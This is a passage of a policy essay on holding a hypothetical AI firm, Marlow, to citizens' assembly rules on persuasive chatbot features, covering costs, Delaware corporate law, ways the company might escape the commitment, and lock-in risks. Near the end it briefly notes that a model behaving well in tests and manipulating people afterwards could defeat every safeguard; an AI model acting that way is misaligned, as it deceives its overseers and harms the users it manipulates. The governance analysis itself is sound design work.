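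France's government gave the fullest account of costs when a member of parliament asked about its citizens' convention on climate (Sitzenstuhl, in *Coût de la convention citoyenne pour le climat*). Facilitation cost €2.1 million, more than a third of the total, while payments to the 150 members came to €489,000. The listed items add up to about €107,000 less than the stated total, and they don't seem to include the ordinary salaries of the fifty or so public employees who helped.

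Assemblies also tend to go over budget. The French convention cost 10% more than the €5.43 million given in an earlier answer published by the Assemblée nationale. *Citizens' Assembly costs run over initial estimates* (The Irish Times) reported that the Irish assembly set up in 2016 had passed its €600,000 estimate after five of its nine meetings. It eventually cost more than €2 million.

Marlow could reasonably budget $4 million a year for the assembly, which is between the Irish and French rates, plus a 25% reserve. The trustee, reviewer and independent engineer might cost another $2 million a year, though that is a guess because nobody has published a budget for such a combination. The total would be $7 million a year. Marlow would put $30 million in escrow at the start, to cover three years' costs and $9 million for lawsuits.

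That is a small sum for a company with a single feature worth $200 million a year. The main expense of the commitment is the revenue Marlow would lose when an assembly forbids something profitable.

### A chief executive who dislikes the result

Suppose the first assembly forbids the sales feature, and a new chief executive tells the engineers to keep it running. The board can overrule her the same day. If it doesn't, the independent engineer tests the product after day 60 and sends the results to the trustee and the organiser. Either can then ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order Marlow to switch the feature off.

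A temporary order might take a few weeks. A full trial might take three months if the court moved as quickly as it did when Twitter sued Elon Musk, and by then Marlow would have earned another $50 million from the feature. The contract would recover part of that money by making Marlow pay to contact and compensate the affected users.

Marlow's employees might threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. That could frighten the board, but the trustee doesn't run the company and has no duty to keep its employees happy.

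She would probably do better to comply in name only. Marlow could rename the feature "shopping help" and say that it only informs people. The reviewer would then have 14 days to decide whether it was still persuasion. To help the reviewer decide, the engineer could give one group of volunteers the feature and another group a version that had no information about them, then compare what the two groups bought. Marlow would find a large difference hard to explain away, but a small one might leave the reviewer unsure, and Marlow would then probably keep the feature.

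### A stockholder vote to repeal the clause

Marlow's board would have to propose the repeal before stockholders could vote on it. The charter requires 80% of the votes unless an assembly has approved the change. The founders have 51%, so they would need another 29 percentage points, or about 59% of everyone else's votes.

Even if they found them, the trustee votes separately as the holder of the only Class P share, and the trust agreement requires the trustee to vote no unless an assembly has agreed. That vote is enough to stop the repeal, and the trustee needs a court only if Marlow files the amendment anyway. The 80% rule is a backup in case a court finds a flaw in the share.

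The founders might instead try to create more Class P shares and give them to a friend, who could outvote the trustee within the class. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets a class vote on any increase in its own shares, but a charter can take that vote away, so Marlow's charter must preserve it. The statute's easier procedure for classes listed on a stock exchange, which the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* clarified in June 2026, doesn't apply to Class P because it is unlisted.

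### A merger or a move to another state

A company can also remove a charter clause by eliminating the whole charter. In a merger, one company absorbs another, and the absorbed company's charter ends. For a merger, the Delaware Code ordinarily requires approval by the board and by holders of a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote. A conversion, which turns a Delaware corporation into a company of another state, requires the same majority under the text of section 266 reproduced by Counsel Stack. Until August 2022, a conversion required every stockholder's consent.

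Delaware's courts generally treat each of these procedures as separate. A company that follows the rules for a merger need not also follow those for an amendment, even if the result is the same. If the 80% requirement in Marlow's charter applied only to repeal, the founders could avoid it by merging Marlow into an empty company they had created, or by reincorporating it in Nevada.

The leading case on such a move is *Maffei v. Palkon*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in February 2025. Gregory Maffei had 43% of the votes in a holding company that had a majority of the votes in the travel company TripAdvisor. In 2023 both boards decided to convert the companies to Nevada corporations, partly because Nevada law gives directors and officers more protection from lawsuits. Richards Layton's *Recent Developments in Delaware Law* (2026) reports that only 5.4% of TripAdvisor's minority stockholders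 and 30.4% of the holding company's voted in favour, but Maffei's side had enough votes to pass both proposals.

Minority stockholders sued Maffei and the directors, who conceded, for the purposes of their motion to dismiss, that Maffei controlled both companies. The Court of Chancery let the case proceed under a strict standard called entire fairness, which requires defendants to prove that a transaction was fair. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed and applied the business judgment rule. It reasoned that the companies had acted on a "clear day", when the move would not have ended any pending or threatened lawsuit. The court considered protection from lawsuits that might never happen too speculative a benefit to show that Maffei and the directors had a conflict of interest.

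After *Maffei*, a stockholder who objects to Marlow's departure can't expect a court to examine whether it is fair. But the case concerned the motives of directors and controlling stockholders. It did not excuse a company from any vote that its own charter requires. Marlow's charter should therefore apply the 80% rule and the trustee's veto to any "amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion or other transaction" that would free its products from the assembly's rules. If Marlow's other stockholders were as willing to leave as the holding company's were, the founders would still fall well short:

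$$51\% + (0.304 \times 49\%) = 65.9\%$$

Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Business Judgment Rule to Clear Day Approval* notes that the stricter standard may still apply when a company moves to escape pending or threatened litigation. The trustee shouldn't rely on this, because a lawsuit to make Marlow switch off a feature is not a claim against its directors personally, and a court might decide the directors gained nothing for themselves by escaping it.

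A buyer could avoid a merger vote at first by purchasing shares on the market. That would give it control of the ordinary votes, but Marlow's charter would stay in force. Delaware lets a parent company absorb a subsidiary without a stockholder vote if the parent owns at least 90% of every class of stock entitled to vote on the merger. The buyer could never meet that requirement, because the trust would hold the only share of one of those classes.

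Stockholders must receive at least 20 days' notice of a vote on a merger or conversion, so the trustee should have time to seek an order before the transaction closes. The trustee would need to act quickly, because judges are very reluctant to separate merged companies. If Marlow did become a Nevada company, its contracts would still bind it and the organiser could sue under them. But section 122(18) is a Delaware law, so a judge might have to reconsider whether a Nevada company's directors could give away so much control.

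### Moving the model to a subsidiary

Marlow might leave its charter unchanged but transfer the model to another company. Under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, stockholders must approve a sale of all or substantially all of a company's assets. Courts read this requirement narrowly. In *Hollinger* (2004), the Court of Chancery let a newspaper company sell its British Telegraph group without a vote, although the group made up about half of the company's value. A transfer to a wholly owned subsidiary needs no vote unless the charter requires one.

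If Marlow's charter said only that "the Corporation" may not sell a forbidden product, a subsidiary might be free to sell it. A company can also put a new parent above itself without a stockholder vote, as Google did when it created Alphabet in 2015.

The clause should therefore cover Marlow and every entity it controls. Marlow might still avoid the clause by giving the model to a joint venture in which it owned 49%, so the clause should also forbid Marlow to transfer or license the model to anyone who hasn't agreed to follow the assembly's rules. The contract could require 45 days' notice of any transfer or licence, which would give the trustee and the organiser time to ask for an order blocking it.

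Nobody could stop the transfer itself without advance notice, since copying a model takes only hours. But a subsidiary has to offer a sales chatbot to the public to earn anything from it. The engineer could test the chatbot within days of its launch, and the court could then order Marlow to make its subsidiary withdraw it. The court would find it much harder to act against an outside buyer that had paid for the model in good faith. If Marlow published the model for anyone to download, no court order could recover all the copies.

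### A starved budget or a rigged question

Governments have stopped holding assemblies without formally deciding to abolish them. Germany's governing parties promised in their coalition agreement to continue the Bundestag's assemblies, then failed to agree on a subject for one. As a result, parliament closed the office that ran them, which the civil liberties group Humanistische Union criticised.

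Marlow would find this harder to do. The organiser draws its money from escrow every February without needing Marlow's consent. If Marlow fails to refill the account on time, the organiser can sue for the shortfall. If the assembly doesn't meet, Marlow may not introduce any new persuasive practice, so its sales staff would want the assembly to go ahead.

Marlow can't rewrite the main question alone, because the charter contains it, but it could still subtly slant the deliberation by influencing which examples the members discuss, which experts they hear and which data they see. DemocracyNext recommends that an organiser separate from the commissioning body have the final say on process, and that an outside group oversee its independence. France's advisory council on economic, social and environmental matters, which hosts the country's citizens' conventions, appointed a panel of guarantors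 for one in 2025 to watch over its fairness and transparency (CESE's *Dossier presse convention citoyenne*).

The French think tank Terra Nova wants the law to make such principles enforceable against both the body that commissions an assembly and the people who organise it (*Citizen’s Climate Convention*). Marlow's contract could do the same. If Marlow withheld evidence, the oversight group could call another witness within days or delay the vote until Marlow complied. The trustee should choose the organiser for a single, non-renewable five-year term, because an organiser hoping for another contract from Marlow might avoid questions Marlow disliked.

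### An emergency claim

Marlow can withdraw a dangerous product at any time, so it needs the emergency power only to do something the assembly has forbidden.

Suppose the assembly has ruled that the chatbot may not press people about their health unless they ask. A dangerous epidemic begins, and Marlow suspends the rule so that its chatbot can urge everyone to get vaccinated. The suspension may well be justified. But Marlow could also try to justify running its forbidden sales feature by claiming that it helps people find scarce medicines.

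The contract requires Marlow to publish its evidence within 24 hours of suspending a rule. The reviewer can end the suspension after a week if the evidence doesn't show a threat of serious harm. Otherwise the organiser recalls the assembly online within six weeks, and the rule returns unless a majority votes to keep it suspended. Marlow can't use the same facts to suspend the rule again.

A false claim would let Marlow run the sales feature for a week and earn about $3.8 million. If the reviewer wrongly accepted the claim, the feature would run for six weeks and earn about $23 million. Marlow should therefore pay any revenue it earns from suspending a rule into escrow, and get it back only if the reviewer or the assembly accepts its claim. This would reduce the incentive to make false claims, at little loss to an honest company.

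### How the devices compare

The table applies the five credibility tests to each device on its own, including a few that Marlow doesn't rely on.

| Device | Who can undo it? | Who can enforce it? | What does a breach cost? | Who controls the process? | Would anyone notice a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Management or the board | Public officials, if it is deceptive | Usually only bad publicity | The company | Only if the company reports it |
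| Public benefit status | The board and a majority of votes | Stockholders with 2% of the shares, or $2 million in a listed company | Very little, because the duty is easy to satisfy | The company | Rarely, because the board assesses itself |
| Trust that elects directors | Whoever holds the override | Usually the company and large stockholders | Directors can lose their seats | The trustees | Only if the trustees can get the information |
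| Charter clause with an 80% rule | The board and 80% of votes, or a bare majority if it omits mergers | Any stockholder | A court order, and possible liability for directors | Whoever the charter names | Not without testing |
| Blocking share | A later assembly | The trustee | A court order to stop sales | Nobody, since the share only blocks | Not without testing |
| Service contract | Both parties, unless the elected members must also agree | The organiser and the elected members | Compensation and a court order | The organiser | Yes, if it includes testing |
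| Escrow | Both parties, if the agreement lets them | The organiser | The company can lose its deposit | The organiser, once it has the money | Yes, when a payment is missing |
| Compliance report | The same people who can change the charter | Stockholders, and regulators if it is false | Liability for false statements | The company, with an outside engineer | Yes, if the engineer is competent |

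Together, the devices remove several of these weaknesses. The organiser can't quietly release Marlow from the contract, because the elected members would have to agree. A trustee that knew nothing about AI would still learn of a breach from the engineer. If a court struck down the Class P share, the charter clause and its 80% rule would remain. If it struck down the clause, the organiser could still sue on the contract.

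However, the devices are not fully independent, because all of them rely on the same engineer to discover a breach and most rely on the Court of Chancery to stop one. A model that behaved well in tests and manipulated people afterwards could defeat all of them. Marlow would also keep some of what it earned before a court acted.

Bankruptcy would be another way out. American bankruptcy law lets a failing company abandon many of its contracts and sell its assets free of most claims against them, so whoever bought the model could probably ignore the assembly. Marlow's founders could also resign, start a new company and hire away its staff, since Marlow's promise doesn't bind them personally.

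### Whether the commitment would lock in mistakes

The main objection to these devices is that a promise Marlow can't easily escape may turn out to be a bad one, and the better the devices work, the harder it is to correct the mistake. An assembly might misunderstand the evidence, or its rules might suit chatbots that talk to people but make little sense once most sales involve one person's AI agent negotiating with another's.

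A mistake in a particular rule wouldn't last long, because a new assembly meets every year. If the first assembly wrongly banned the $200 million feature, the ban would take effect in late November and the next assembly could lift it the following September. Marlow would lose about ten months' revenue from the feature, or $167 million. That is a serious loss, but company boards also make mistakes of that size.

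Mistakes in the structure are worse because an assembly can't fix them by itself. If 150 people turn out to be too many, or the charter's question is badly worded, the board and the stockholders must approve a change to the charter.

An expiry date is the simplest answer. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, so that the dead could not govern the living. Madison replied that people would trust rights less as the date approached. Marlow's promise would have the same problem. The company could wait for the promise to expire if it regretted making it, or hold back a controversial product during the promise's last year until the rules ended.

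Review by a second assembly deals with this better. Every five years, 150 people who have never served before would decide whether to keep the commitment, change it or end it. Ovadya and colleagues put decisions about how the process itself should run at the top of their scale. If the review assembly approved a change, an ordinary majority of stockholders could adopt it with the trustee's consent. If the review never took place, the commitment would continue, so Marlow couldn't escape it by preventing the review. Marlow could also call one early review in each five-year term, but no more, so that it couldn't keep asking until it got the answer it wanted.

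A company with a good reason to change the structure would still have to persuade 150 strangers, who might refuse and might be wrong. But Marlow's founders have a similar power, since nobody can outvote their 51%, and investors bought shares anyway.

A narrow scope limits the damage from any remaining error. A wrong rule on persuasion costs Marlow money, and Marlow can always obey it by switching something off. A wrong decision to release a dangerous model might be impossible to reverse, so the lock-in objection is much stronger for such decisions. A company should not give an assembly binding power over them until it has seen several assemblies decide smaller questions well. Five years would give Marlow five sets of rules to judge by. A two-year trial might end before the courts had settled the first dispute.
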